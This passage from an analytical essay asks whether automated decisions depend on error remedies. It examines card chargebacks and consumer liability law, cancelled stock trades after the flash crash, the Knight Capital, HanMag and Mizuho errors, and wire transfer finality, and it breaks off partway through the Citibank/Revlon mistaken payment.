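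The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Huq would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical component. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the premise that human judgement is so flawed that machines must be an improvement, and argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. If this is true of decisions about people generally, Huq's exception would cover much of what he wants to leave to machines. The disagreement therefore depends on how many ordinary decisions, such as whether someone counts as homeless, involve a moral question.

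Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, take a position between the two sides. They want both regulation of whole systems and an individual right to contest AI decisions, including those made by private companies. They study several existing arrangements, including the Fair Credit Billing Act, the American statute behind the card dispute rules. A right to contest a decision after it takes effect is a form of recourse, so their proposal is compatible with removing human review from many decisions. They differ from the recourse thesis in treating the remedy as something people are owed, even when it would be cheaper for a firm not to provide one.

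Those who want a person to decide first should expect remedies to exist on paper before automation and to weaken as automation spreads. France restricted automated profiling in official decisions as early as 1978, and the EU adopted a forerunner of Article 22 in 1995, but Huq found that neither had much practical effect. They should also expect systems whose decisions can't be reversed to do the most damage, and public anger to then bring people back into the process. Finally, they should expect remedies to go mainly to people with the time and knowledge to pursue them. Huq also expects this and sees it as a reason to doubt appeals, whereas Citron responds by calling for better notice and hearings.

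### Five questions that divide the accounts

1. Which came first, the remedy or the automation? The recourse thesis requires the remedy to come first, and the low-stakes account expects it later. Dates alone can mislead, though. The *Goldberg* hearings predate Colorado's software by more than 30 years, and it was cost that drove the agencies to automate. Some sign that the people who removed the reviewers were relying on the remedy would be much better evidence.

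2. What happens where undo is missing? If firms automate large decisions anyway and nobody builds a substitute, the recourse thesis is in trouble. If people keep adding refunds and frozen accounts to payments that were supposed to be final, prevention isn't doing enough.

3. Who obtains the remedy? A refund scheme can look generous in the rules and still fail most of the people it is meant for, because they received no notice or gave up. In that case the firm saves the cost of review and its customers or claimants bear the errors. The welfare debt cases are the most important evidence here.

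4. Can the errors be pooled? A firm that adds ten cents to every payment is betting that errors will arrive separately, and so is an insurer that sets a premium. A programming mistake like Colorado's reaches everyone whose case falls under the rule.

5. Can an AI agent's acts be undone? If they can, firms can copy the card networks and deal with errors when somebody complains. If they can't, the remaining choices are to compensate people, to limit what the agent is able to do, or to have a person approve the action first. The answer may be different for a deleted file and a sent email, even when the same agent is responsible for both.

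## Card payments: chargebacks and who absorbs a wrong charge

Card payments are the standard example of automation that depends on people being able to get errors corrected, and their history is long enough to check whether those remedies came before the automation. When a payment is disputed, federal law determines what the issuer, the bank that issued the card, owes its customer. The rules of the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, determine whether the issuer can recover the money from the shop. The issuer may therefore have to refund the customer and bear the loss itself.

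### From complaint to arbitration

Suppose a cardholder finds a $100 charge from an online shop for headphones she never ordered and disputes it with the issuer. If the charge is on a credit card, she hasn't paid yet and can leave the $100 off her next payment. The issuer may credit her account provisionally, but CFPB rules don't require it to. If the charge is on a debit card, the money has already left her account, so a quick provisional credit matters much more.

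The issuer then sends the charge back through the network with a code for the reason. The codes cover technical faults such as an expired authorization, clerical errors such as double billing, goods that never came or weren't as promised, and fraud. The network takes the $100 from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop and usually adds a fee. If the shop has gone bankrupt, its bank bears the loss. Because of this risk, banks vet a shop's business before they agree to handle its card payments, rather than vetting each sale.

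The shop can accept the chargeback or answer it with evidence, such as a signed receipt. If it answers, the money goes back to the shop. The issuer can return the charge a second time, normally after the customer has rebutted the shop's evidence. As a last resort, the shop can ask the network to arbitrate. The loser pays the costs, which have been around $250, so arbitrating over a $100 sale makes sense only if the shop has a better than 71% chance of winning. For a $1,000 sale, the threshold is 20%. Many small disputes will therefore go to whichever side is more willing to continue, which isn't always the side that is right.

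### What the law guarantees the cardholder

Under Regulation Z, the federal rule for credit cards, a cardholder owes at most $50 of a thief's spending. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* reduces this to nothing if the thief used only the card number, as in a telephone or internet order, because the issuer can't identify who placed the order. If the issuer sues a customer over a disputed payment, it has to prove that the use was authorized, according to the statute on the federal government's govinfo site.

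The cap on a cardholder's liability for unauthorized charges doesn't cover charges by someone she allowed to use the card. If she lends her card to a colleague who overspends, she is liable for the colleague's charges until she tells the issuer that the colleague may no longer use it. This rule will matter when cardholders let AI agents use their cards.

Under Regulation Z, it is also a billing error if goods arrive late, go to the wrong place or never arrive. Poor quality in goods the customer has accepted is not a billing error, but she has a separate right to raise most of the claims she has against the shop against the card issuer instead. She must first try to settle with the shop, the purchase must normally exceed $50, and it must have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. These limits suit local purchases better than online ones.

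Regulation E covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, including debit card payments. The CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* gives the bank 10 business days to decide. The bank can take longer if it credits the disputed sum within those 10 days, though it may hold back up to $50 if it has reason to suspect theft. The customer can spend the credit while the bank investigates. If the bank decides against her and takes the money back, it must keep honouring her cheques for five business days without charging overdraft fees.

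| | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to dispute an error | 60 days after the statement | 60 days after the statement |
| Time to resolve it | Two billing cycles, 90 days at most | 10 business days, or 45 days with provisional credit (90 for shop purchases) |
| The money meanwhile | Customer may withhold it | Bank must generally credit it after 10 business days |
| Customer's largest loss to a thief | $50 | $50, $500 or more, depending on how soon she reports it |
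| Goods never arrived | Counts as an error | Not on the list of errors |

The debit card caps depend on how quickly the customer reports the theft. According to eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft can lose at most $50, and one who waits longer can lose up to $500. If she hasn't reported a theft within 60 days after the bank sent the statement showing it, she can lose everything the thief takes from then until she reports it, provided the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented those losses. A credit card customer who misses the 60-day deadline for disputing an error still has the $50 cap.

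Card networks often protect customers more than the law requires. Visa and Mastercard require a form of "zero liability" for customers, which overrides the Regulation E caps because it is more generous, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Consumer's Liability for Unauthorized Transfers*. But some other network rules are stricter on customers than the law. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* mention rules that start the 60 days at the date of the payment instead of the statement, and others that let a bank send the customer to the shop first. Examiners have found banks breaking the 60-day requirement and taking longer than 10 business days without giving the provisional credit they owed, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*.

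### Where the $100 ends up

In this illustration, the headphones cost the shop $60, and it pays $3 in card fees, of which the issuer gets $2. The shop does not get these fees back after a dispute. It also pays a $20 fee for each chargeback, the amount PayPal has charged. Contesting the chargeback costs the shop $10 in staff time, and each dispute costs the issuer $15.

| What happened | Cardholder pays | Shop | Issuer |
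|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine sale, no dispute | $100 | +$37 | +$2 |
| Thief orders online, shop loses the dispute | $0 | −$83 | −$13 |
| Thief uses the card in a shop, issuer bears the loss | $0 | +$37 | −$113 |
| Customer falsely denies the order, shop contests and wins | $100 | +$7 | −$13 |

An online shop is usually liable when a thief uses a stolen card number. In a physical shop, the issuer generally bears the loss unless the shop has not installed a chip reader. The cardholder pays nothing in either case.

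By the cost rule, a $2 check that catches 80% of bad orders is worth its cost to the issuer in a physical shop if more than about 2% of payments are fraudulent. Online, where the issuer passes most of the loss to the shop, the threshold is about 19% for the issuer and 3% for the shop. Chargebacks therefore give the issuer much less reason to have people review online payments, but they give the shop a reason to look at suspicious orders before shipping them, so some human review may move from the issuer to the shop.

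### Did the remedies come first?

Bank of America launched the BankAmericard, which later became Visa, in Fresno, California, in September 1958. Each shop had to telephone for approval only if a sale exceeded its floor limit. Nobody at the bank looked at smaller sales until the paper slips came in.

The bank had also stopped reviewing loans one at a time. Previously a customer who wanted to buy a refrigerator on credit had to see a loan officer, and the bank could repossess the refrigerator if she didn't pay. The card let her borrow for anything, and the bank had nothing to repossess. By the time it had mailed out two million cards, many customers were failing to pay. Delinquencies reached 22%, compared with 4% on ordinary instalment loans, and the bank officially lost $8.8 million in 15 months. It survived by withdrawing cards, dropping dishonest shops and collecting fees and interest from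 everyone else. The card was making a profit by May 1961, although one historian doubts that the bank's figures included all the costs. The bank at first kept the profit quiet.

The bank gave up both the loan officer and the right to repossess, which counts against the strong claim that firms need recourse before they drop human review. The fees and interest were a form of pooling, but the bank hadn't arranged enough of it beforehand to cover the losses.

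Larger sales still required a telephone call, and a card from another bank could require two. The calls took minutes, which put off both shops and customers. In June 1970 Omniswitch, a New York service for Master Charge (now Mastercard), began passing requests to the issuers' computers, which approved or refused them without a person deciding. Congress enacted the $50 cap on 26 October 1970, and it took effect 90 days later. *Automating Authorization* records that National BankAmericard, which took over the BankAmericard system, put its own electronic authorization system into production in April 1973. Omniswitch and other regional services were already running by then, although Visa's timeline calls National BankAmericard's system the first of its kind.

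The dispute procedure for credit cards came later still, when Congress passed the Fair Credit Billing Act on 28 October 1974. The liability limits for debit cards, in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, date from 10 November 1978, according to the statute book on govinfo.

The order of events only weakly supports the recourse thesis. The $50 cap came two and a half years before the national BankAmericard system, but computers were already approving some payments four months before Congress passed the cap. The right to dispute a billing error, which is closer to what most people mean by a chargeback, came 18 months after the national system. Banks may have forgiven customers voluntarily or under network rules before then, which would support the thesis. But the bankers who wanted computers complained mainly about slow telephone calls and about thieves who kept their purchases under the floor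 limit.

Computers helped with both problems. One processor cut its average approval time to 22 seconds, and then to seven once shops had terminals. Because a computer could check a small sale as cheaply as a large one, banks could also drop floor limits. In October 1971 an Ohio bank began a trial in which computers checked every purchase. The computer replaced a person on large sales and added a check on small ones, which had previously had none.

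The cap may have encouraged this by making the banks pay for most of a thief's spending. But the banks had reason to act before the cap, because bank card fraud had already risen from about $140,000 in 1967 to $2.2 million in 1969, on one much-disputed estimate. The same wave of fraud and unsolicited cards led to congressional hearings in 1967. Remedies and automation seem to have developed together, largely in response to the same losses.

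A system from early 1971 supports the weak claim, that recourse widens the range of decisions firms automate, better than any of these dates do. Credit Systems Incorporated, which handled cards for banks in Missouri, Kansas, Illinois and Kentucky, let shops enter a sale on a touch-tone telephone. Its computer could approve a sale but never refused one. If its rules didn't allow an approval, it passed the call to a person, who looked at the account and decided. The company's reasons are unknown, but a wrong approval can come off the bill later, while a wrong refusal embarrasses a genuine customer at the till. If that was the reason, the firm automated the reversible decision and kept a person for the other. But the calls that reached a person were also the doubtful ones, which a sensible firm might have sent to a person anyway.

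### Customers who dispute genuine purchases

Some customers dispute charges for things they did buy, which the industry calls friendly fraud. A buyer may receive headphones and deny having ordered them. Others dispute a charge by mistake, for example because they don't recognise the shop's name on the statement.

The rules that protect honest customers also protect dishonest ones. An issuer can't require a customer to make a statement under penalty of perjury. It may not close her account just because she disputed a charge in good faith, and good faith is hard to disprove. It may also pay a claim without investigating, which makes lying easier.

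False disputes are hard to count because records list successful ones as fraud or as a failure by the merchant. A 2014 benchmark report from Cybersource, a payments company, found that merchants contested 60% of chargebacks and won about 41% of those, or about a quarter of the total. That figure is old and only a rough guide to how many disputes are false. A merchant can win against an honest customer who kept poor records, or lose to a dishonest one because a parcel had no tracking number.

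If a shop has a 41% chance of winning, contesting a $100 chargeback is worth up to $41 of staff time, but contesting a $15 one is worth only about $6. Small false claims will therefore often succeed even when the shop could disprove them.

Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 rule, introduced in 2023, makes it much easier for a shop to contest a chargeback when a customer says somebody else used her card for an online purchase. If the shop can show two earlier purchases on the same card that she didn't dispute, and enough details match the disputed one, such as the device, internet address, delivery address or login, the card issuer bears the loss instead of the shop. Software can make the comparison, so even the later review may no longer need a person.

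A purchase that a teenager makes with his mother's laptop and login will match her own purchases. The shop can't use the rule against a new customer, because she has no earlier purchases to compare. The match also determines only which business pays. Federal law still requires the issuer to investigate the customer's complaint reasonably before billing her for the headphones, and a matching internet address may not be enough.

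### Limits on disputes, and guarantees against them

The networks also penalise shops that attract too many disputes. In April 2025 Visa merged five fraud and dispute programs into the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, which holds the shops' banks responsible. A bank can pass a fine on to the shop or stop handling its payments.

This can make a single dispute cost a shop far more than $83. Suppose a network acts when disputes exceed one in every 100 sales, and a shop with 10,000 sales a month has had 100 disputes. With one more, the shop could lose the ability to take cards. It should therefore refund almost anyone who complains, including people it believes are lying, before the complaint becomes a chargeback. The limit pushes bad shops out, but it also makes false complaints more profitable.

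Some fraud-screening companies sell shops chargeback guarantees. The company's software approves or rejects each order, and the company repays the shop if an approved order turns out to be fraudulent. This is a private form of risk pooling, and it lets a small shop accept orders without its staff reviewing them.

Under the guarantee, the company pays for wrong approvals but not for wrong refusals. Suppose it charges 50 cents on a $100 order and repays the full $100 if the order is fraudulent. It then loses money on average by approving any order with more than a 0.5% chance of fraud. On the earlier figures, the shop would gain on average from accepting an order with up to a 31% chance of fraud, leaving aside the network's penalties. Unless the contract sets a minimum approval rate, the company would refuse many orders that the shop would want. The company also cannot easily spread its losses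 if thieves find a weakness in its software, because they can exploit it against all its clients at once.

### The shops' complaint

Shops object that they pay for a protection that buyers receive. The issuer approved the online shop's payment request, and the shop still lost $83. The issuer's software made the mistake, and the issuer generally knows more than the shop about the cardholder's usual spending. Shops can also say they pay twice. Part of the card fee, known as interchange, goes from the shop's bank to the issuer, and was originally meant to compensate issuers for the cost and risk of giving credit. National BankAmericard fixed it at 1.95% in the early 1970s. As computers reduced those costs and risks, shops argued that the fee should fall. Visa has defended it as a way of keeping both sides of the system profitable.

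Card issuers also complain that they bear the losses, as in America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser*. Their complaint and the merchants' can both be true, since issuers generally bear the cost of fraud in physical shops and merchants generally bear it online.

The reply to the shops is that cards save them money and bring them customers. Ken Larkin, who worked on the BankAmericard, remembered a merchant from the card's early days who employed three people to keep customers' accounts, some for less than $5. The merchant paid to post the bills and then waited months for the money. With the card, the bank paid shops at once and took on the risk that customers wouldn't pay. Buyers should also be more willing to order from an unfamiliar shop if they can get their money back, which helps small online sellers most.

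A shop can usually spread the cost as well. If it loses $83 on one sale in 200, it can recover the loss by charging about 42 cents more on each of the others. Customers who never dispute a charge then pay for those who do. The Fair Credit Billing Act partly addresses this by forbidding card companies to stop shops from offering cash discounts. Customers who don't want the protection can then pay less, at least in principle.

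This reply is strongest when the shop caused the problem. A seller who ships the wrong headphones could have prevented the error at the lowest cost, so the chargeback puts the loss in the right place. The reply is much weaker for stolen card numbers, which the issuer is usually better placed than the shop to notice. It also helps little if the shop's margin is small. A shop that makes $2 on a $100 order loses $118 in goods and fees when an order is fraudulent, and needs about 60 good sales to recover. Such a shop may reasonably ask to be paid by bank transfer, which has no chargeback and leaves the buyer with more of the risk.

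## Stock trading: cancelled trades and the firms that could not cancel

A cardholder can dispute almost any charge, but a stock trader usually cannot undo a mistaken trade. Exchanges and regulators will cancel an executed trade, known as a trade bust, only if its price was clearly wrong. Someone who buys the wrong company's shares at the market price has to keep them or sell them. One reason is that the other party to a mistaken trade has usually done nothing wrong. A shop that never sent the goods should refund the customer, but a pension fund that accepted a good price had no way of knowing that the other trader's software was broken.

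### How a trade bust works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, can void trades in exchange-listed stocks that take place away from the exchanges. The exchanges have similar rules. Under *Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, FINRA compares the trade's price with a reference price, normally the last sale reported anywhere in the market before the trade. FINRA voids the trade if the difference is too large, and the permitted difference depends on the stock's price and on how many stocks the error affects.

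| What the error affects | Gap that voids a trade, normal hours | Gap that voids a trade, other hours |
|---|---|---|
| One to four stocks, $25 or less | 10% | 20% |
| One to four stocks, over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| One to four stocks, over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| Five to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a single stock worth $40 trades at an odd price at 8 p.m. FINRA would normally void a purchase at $44 and let one at $43.90 stand, although the second buyer overpaid by almost as much. A FINRA officer should usually act within 30 minutes, or by the start of trading the next day in extraordinary circumstances. A broker hurt by the decision can generally appeal, unless FINRA made it jointly with the exchanges.

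The rule now matters mostly outside regular trading hours. Between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m., most listed stocks have price bands under a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* explains that the system prevents trades outside the band when a stock's price moves suddenly. During those hours FINRA reviews a trade only in a few situations, such as when the stock has no bands, the bands were unavailable, or a broker's technical fault produced a trade outside them. In the last case the broker can ask for a review if it certifies that a genuine fault was responsible, but investors have no right to ask for one.

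If a broker's software buys a million unwanted shares at prices inside the band, the broker generally has no remedy under this rule, however obvious the mistake. The bands limit how wrong a price can be, but not the number of shares.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Before price bands, American exchanges let bad trades happen and cancelled some of them afterwards. On 6 May 2010 share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what is now called the flash crash. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff at the two main market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the afternoon. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from nearly $40 to one cent and recovered within seconds. They had reached a stub quote, a placeholder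 price that a dealer posts to satisfy a duty to quote without expecting anyone to accept it.

The exchanges and FINRA cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, out of more than seven million trades in the worst 20 minutes. They cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the price at 2:40 p.m. Someone who sold a $40 stock for $16 got the shares back, while someone who sold it for $16.10 lost $23.90 a share. Trades between 30% and 60% below the 2:40 price were not cancelled, including 4,340 in exchange-traded funds, which are funds that trade like shares.

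The two agencies' staff called the 60% line "relatively high", since exchanges typically chose 10% to 20% for an error in one or a few stocks. The exchanges had adopted written thresholds only seven months earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011), but their rules let them choose a higher figure when they saw fit. BATS, one of the exchanges, said the delay that day came from agreeing on the figure.

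In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that removed most of this discretion (SEC 2010). The 10%, 5% and 3% thresholds for small errors already existed, and the main addition was a fixed 30% line for errors in 20 or more stocks. If that line had applied in May, the exchanges would have voided those 4,340 fund trades too, assuming they used the same reference price. SEC chair Mary Schapiro said clear standards would provide "certainty in advance" about which trades would be cancelled (SEC 2010). That matters to a trader deciding within seconds whether to buy in a falling market.

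The 30% line also means that the remedy gets weaker as an error spreads. Suppose a fault makes $40 stocks trade at $35 during normal hours, a gap of 12.5%. The exchange cancels the trades if the fault affects ten stocks but lets them stand if it affects 20. One commenter on the proposal worried that a trader could deliberately cause an error in one more stock to trigger the 30% threshold. FINRA's stated reason for the rule is that, with so many trades affected, the market may need immediate finality. That's a reasonable concern, but the rule leaves the least recourse for correlated errors.

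The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had no trades to cancel that afternoon, probably because its system slowed trading when prices moved sharply. This is some evidence that preventing bad trades is better than cancelling them afterward, although about 83% of the affected securities didn't trade on NYSE at all. Some people thought the slowdown had sent orders to other exchanges and made prices there worse.

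Regulators then turned to prevention. In June 2010 they introduced five-minute pauses for any large stock whose price moved 10% in five minutes, and in November they banned stub quotes. Price bands later replaced the pauses, which Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, describe as an earlier attempt to deal with extraordinary volatility.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

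Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American trading in listed shares, made a different kind of error on 1 August 2012. Most of its trades were at plausible prices, but Knight had no reason to make them.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop sending them to the market once the customer's order was filled. Before a software update, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused the switch that had once turned this function on. Knight had also moved the counter that used to stop the old code, so the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders were filled. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the server sent millions of orders in 45 minutes to fill 212 customer orders,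 which led to four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. Getting out of those positions cost it more than $460 million.

The loss averaged about $115 a trade. Under the cost rule, hardly anyone would pay a person to check trades that lose so little, and a person who checked the 212 customer orders would have found nothing wrong. Checking the software would have been more useful. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for a second review of the installation could have prevented the event. Having one reviewer check eight servers would have been much cheaper than any review of the trades.

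Knight had people watching, but people on hand to step in don't help much if they can't tell what is going wrong. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the monitoring tool didn't show the firm's limits, raise alarms or stop orders. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, and nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. The technology team then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to those servers.

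Rexrode (2012), in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*, reported that NYSE examined about 140 stocks and cancelled trades in only six smaller ones, including Wizzard Software, which had risen from $3.50 to more than $14. Harley-Davidson had dropped 12%, to $37.84, and Abercrombie & Fitch had risen 9%. Both moves were well above the 5% cancellation threshold that applied to isolated errors in stocks at those prices. Because so many stocks were involved, the threshold was probably 30%, and both moves were far below that.

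Knight's shareholders lost about 70% of their stake, and a group of other firms rescued the company. Schapiro said afterwards that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Cancelling the trades would have taken money from people who had sold to Knight at a good price, some of whom might already have spent it on other shares. Those sellers had received a windfall, though, and cancelling would have helped some other investors, who had paid worse prices because Knight was moving the market. But leaving the loss with Knight put it on the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, as Calabresi and Melamed recommend.

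The SEC refused to undo Knight's error and also fined the firm $12 million for not preventing it. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule, adopted after the flash crash, requires brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders before they reach the market.

### HanMag and Mizuho

HanMag Securities was a small Korean broker that traded options with software. On 12 December 2013, a worker set up the software's interest-rate calculation to divide the number of days remaining by zero instead of 365. When the market opened, the program offered to sell one option for 0.51 points, although buyers were willing to pay 32.5. *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures* (Song, 2014) reports a loss of 46.2 billion won in 143 seconds, at a firm with 20 billion won of capital. If HanMag lost money at a steady rate, its capital was gone in about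 a minute.

HanMag asked the Korea Exchange to hold back settlement. The exchange instead paid the firms on the other side the next day, from a joint fund its members had contributed to, according to Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*. This pooling protected the firms that had gained from the error but not HanMag, which had made it. Song reports that large foreign banks and brokers unexpectedly had to absorb losses as a result.

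Most of the firms that had gained gave the money back, but one hedge fund kept about 36 billion won, more than three-quarters of the total. HanMag went bankrupt, and its trustee sued the fund. Under Korean law, someone who makes a grossly negligent mistake can cancel the deal only if the other side knew of the mistake and exploited it. The courts found that the fund had placed many of its orders before the market opened and had traded in the same way before and after that day. An absurd price was not enough to prove that the fund knew of the mistake. The Supreme Court rejected the trustee's appeal in April 2023, more than nine years after the trades.

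After HanMag's bankruptcy, the exchange began to reject or correct orders too far from the last price, and introduced a "kill switch" that lets a broker cancel all the orders from a faulty program. Yoon reported in *KRX to cancel 'fat finger' trading errors* that the exchange also created a relief scheme for derivatives errors that cost 10 billion won or more, and planned to extend it to shares. That threshold is high enough that a firm of HanMag's size could lose almost half its capital without qualifying.

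On 8 December 2005 Mizuho Securities, a Japanese broker, meant to sell one share in a staffing company called J-Com for ¥610,000, but instead offered 610,000 shares for ¥1 each. It tried to cancel the order immediately, but the Tokyo Stock Exchange's computer failed to process the cancellation, and Mizuho lost more than ¥40 billion. The Japan Times reported that in 2013 the Tokyo High Court upheld an award of about ¥10.7 billion against the exchange because it should have suspended trading promptly.

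A person at Mizuho made the original mistake, but software made the loss far larger by failing to process the attempted correction. The court could compensate Mizuho because the exchange was also at fault. Mizuho still recovered only about a quarter of its loss and waited more than seven years for the High Court's ruling, a remedy too small and slow for most firms to rely on for survival.

### When the cancellation causes the loss

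Traders rarely make one trade in isolation, which makes cancelling trades riskier than refunding a card payment. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares of a $40 stock at $15 each in the middle of a crash and sells them a minute later at $35. It has made $20,000 and no longer holds any of the shares. If the exchange voids the purchase but not the sale, the firm owes 1,000 shares. The price has meanwhile returned to $40, so the firm loses $5,000 replacing them, even though its purchase helped steady the market.

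This fear affected trading during the flash crash itself. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators' final report, in which firms said the risk of cancelled trades was one factor in deciding whether to keep trading. Some withdrew at least part of their business from the market, which left fewer buyers to stop the fall. The possibility of cancellation can therefore cause some of the bad prices that cancellation is meant to correct.

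Four of the nine commenters on the 2010 rules wanted exchanges to adjust the price of such trades instead of cancelling them. In the example, the firm would have paid more for its 1,000 shares but would still have had them to deliver. The SEC approved the thresholds without this change and said it would keep working on how to resolve bad trades.

The longer a cancellation takes, the more trades people make that depend on the original one. In June 2010, an error credited several brokers' accounts with ten times the right number of US Bancorp preferred shares, which then traded for three days at about $80 instead of about $800. NYSE announced in July that the trades would stand because its rule required action by the next trading day at the latest. Four days later, it reinterpreted the rule and said it would void all three days' trades, so anyone who had relied on the deadline or the first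 announcement turned out to be wrong. FINRA's current rule explicitly covers such cases, but it doesn't let FINRA void trades that have reached their settlement date.

Small investors had the same trouble on a much larger scale in August 2024. Blue Ocean runs an American trading system that lets Koreans trade American shares during the Korean day. On 5 August, as markets around the world fell, the system couldn't handle the number of orders, and Blue Ocean cancelled every trade from 2:45 p.m. onwards. Asia Business Daily's *630 Billion Won in Canceled Trades*, a column citing the Korean financial regulator, puts the total at 630 billion won across about 90,000 accounts at 19 brokers, or about 7 million won (roughly $5,000) per account.

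After the cancellation, an investor who had sold shares at $100 that afternoon still owned them. If the price was $90 by the time the regular American market opened, she had lost $10 a share. Some investors couldn't sell even at $90, because their brokers were still sorting out the cancelled orders and couldn't trade normally. Investors who had bought shares that then fell would have gained from the cancellation, so the total effect is unclear. Blue Ocean denied liability, pointing out that American regulators had not penalised it. The brokers also denied liability, citing terms that exempt them from losses due to events beyond their control.

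Blue Ocean cancelled trades whether or not their prices were wrong, and for 90,000 accounts the reversal was itself an automated error with no recourse. The trading also took place overnight, when American price bands don't operate. The *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, from the LULD Plan committee that runs the bands, found no need to recalibrate them but noted continuing work on bands for overnight trading.

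### Which came first

FINRA's rule took effect in 1990, so brokers had a way to cancel some bad trades long before Knight's router failed. This gives the recourse thesis some support, since exchanges would perhaps have been slower to let software trade if nobody could cancel a sale at one cent. But until 2010 nobody could be sure which trades an exchange would cancel in a crisis, and firms used trading software anyway. Knight relied on its router although the rules had never mainly targeted its kind of error, and HanMag traded options automatically without any relief scheme. The clearer thresholds came after the flash crash, and Korea's scheme came after HanMag's collapse.

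The strong claim, that firms drop human review only when they have recourse, fits stock trading poorly. The firms dropped review even though they risked large sums with little prospect of recovering them. Speed explains their behaviour better, because a person can't approve four million orders in 45 minutes, and a firm that insisted on human review would have had to leave the business. The low-stakes account also fits the individual trades, but it doesn't fit Knight's losses at all, because one cause produced all the errors at once.

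After these disasters, firms and their regulators added price bands, order limits and kill switches, as the prevention account predicts, rather than having people approve trades. In a market-wide crash, though, a price band treats mistaken and frightened sellers alike, and it would not have stopped most of Knight's trades.

Regulators had reasons to cancel trades only in narrow circumstances. Other traders need to know whether their trades will stand, and an innocent counterparty shouldn't have to pay for someone else's bug. A generous rule would also have made firms more careless, because a broker that can keep its profitable trades and ask to cancel the losing ones has little reason to pay for a second technician. In June 2010 Nasdaq settled with 20 firms, for $10,000 each, after reviewing their safeguards against erroneous orders and frivolous cancellation requests. Its guidance told firms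 not to use cancellation as a substitute for proper trading systems.

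## Bank transfers: payments that were final until refunds were added

Like a mistaken trade, a mistaken bank transfer is hard to undo because someone else now has the money and may have done nothing wrong. American law makes a wire transfer final very early and mostly leaves the sender to recover a mistaken payment from whoever received it. Britain's instant transfers are still just as final, but since October 2024 banks there have had to repay most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money.

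### When a wire becomes final

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for American states, governs wires in the United States. A wire is a chain of payment orders in which the payer instructs her bank and her bank instructs the recipient's bank, sometimes through another bank. The wire becomes final when the recipient's bank accepts the order it receives. Acceptance is automatic on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire system, because the Federal Reserve credits the recipient's bank as soon as the order arrives, according to a comment published by the D.C. Council (1992).

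The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025) gives New York's version of the rules on cancelling payment orders. Before a bank accepts an order, the sender can cancel it by giving the bank a reasonable opportunity to act. After that, she needs the bank's agreement or a rule of the transfer system that allows cancellation without it. Once the recipient's bank has accepted, cancellation also requires that the payment was unauthorized or that the sender mistakenly sent a duplicate, paid someone who wasn't entitled to the money, or paid too much.

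Suppose a clerk paying a supplier $5,000 types $50,000. The supplier's bank may agree to correct the order and then try to recover the extra $45,000 from the supplier under the general law on mistaken payments. But it doesn't have to agree, and it has little reason to if the supplier has spent the money. The sender is also normally liable for any loss and legal fees the bank incurs because of the attempt to cancel.

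A mistyped account number can be worse, because if the name and number on an order identify different people, the recipient's bank may rely on the number without checking that they match, according to the uniform text in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate*. This suits a bank whose software reads only the number. The rule makes automation cheaper by limiting the bank's responsibility for errors, which is nearly the opposite of the recourse thesis.

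If a thief sends the order, the bank must generally refund the customer with interest, according to Counsel Stack's *Refund of Payment and Duty of Customer to Report* (2026). But many business customers agree to a security procedure, such as a code or a call to confirm the order. Under the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2026), if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it followed it in good faith, the order binds the customer even if she didn't authorize it. According to Public.Law's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, she can still avoid the loss by proving that the thief was not someone she had trusted with payments, and did not get into her systems or obtain the codes from a source she controlled. It doesn't matter whether she was at fault. A company whose employee opens an infected attachment can therefore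 lose the whole sum, whereas a credit card customer would lose at most $50.

If the thief instead persuades the customer to send the money herself, she has authorized the order, and her bank owes her no refund under these rules. Her best hope is that the recipient's bank will cancel the payment before the thief empties the account.

### Citibank's $894 million

On 11 August 2020 Citibank, which was handling payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the rest of the loan three years early.

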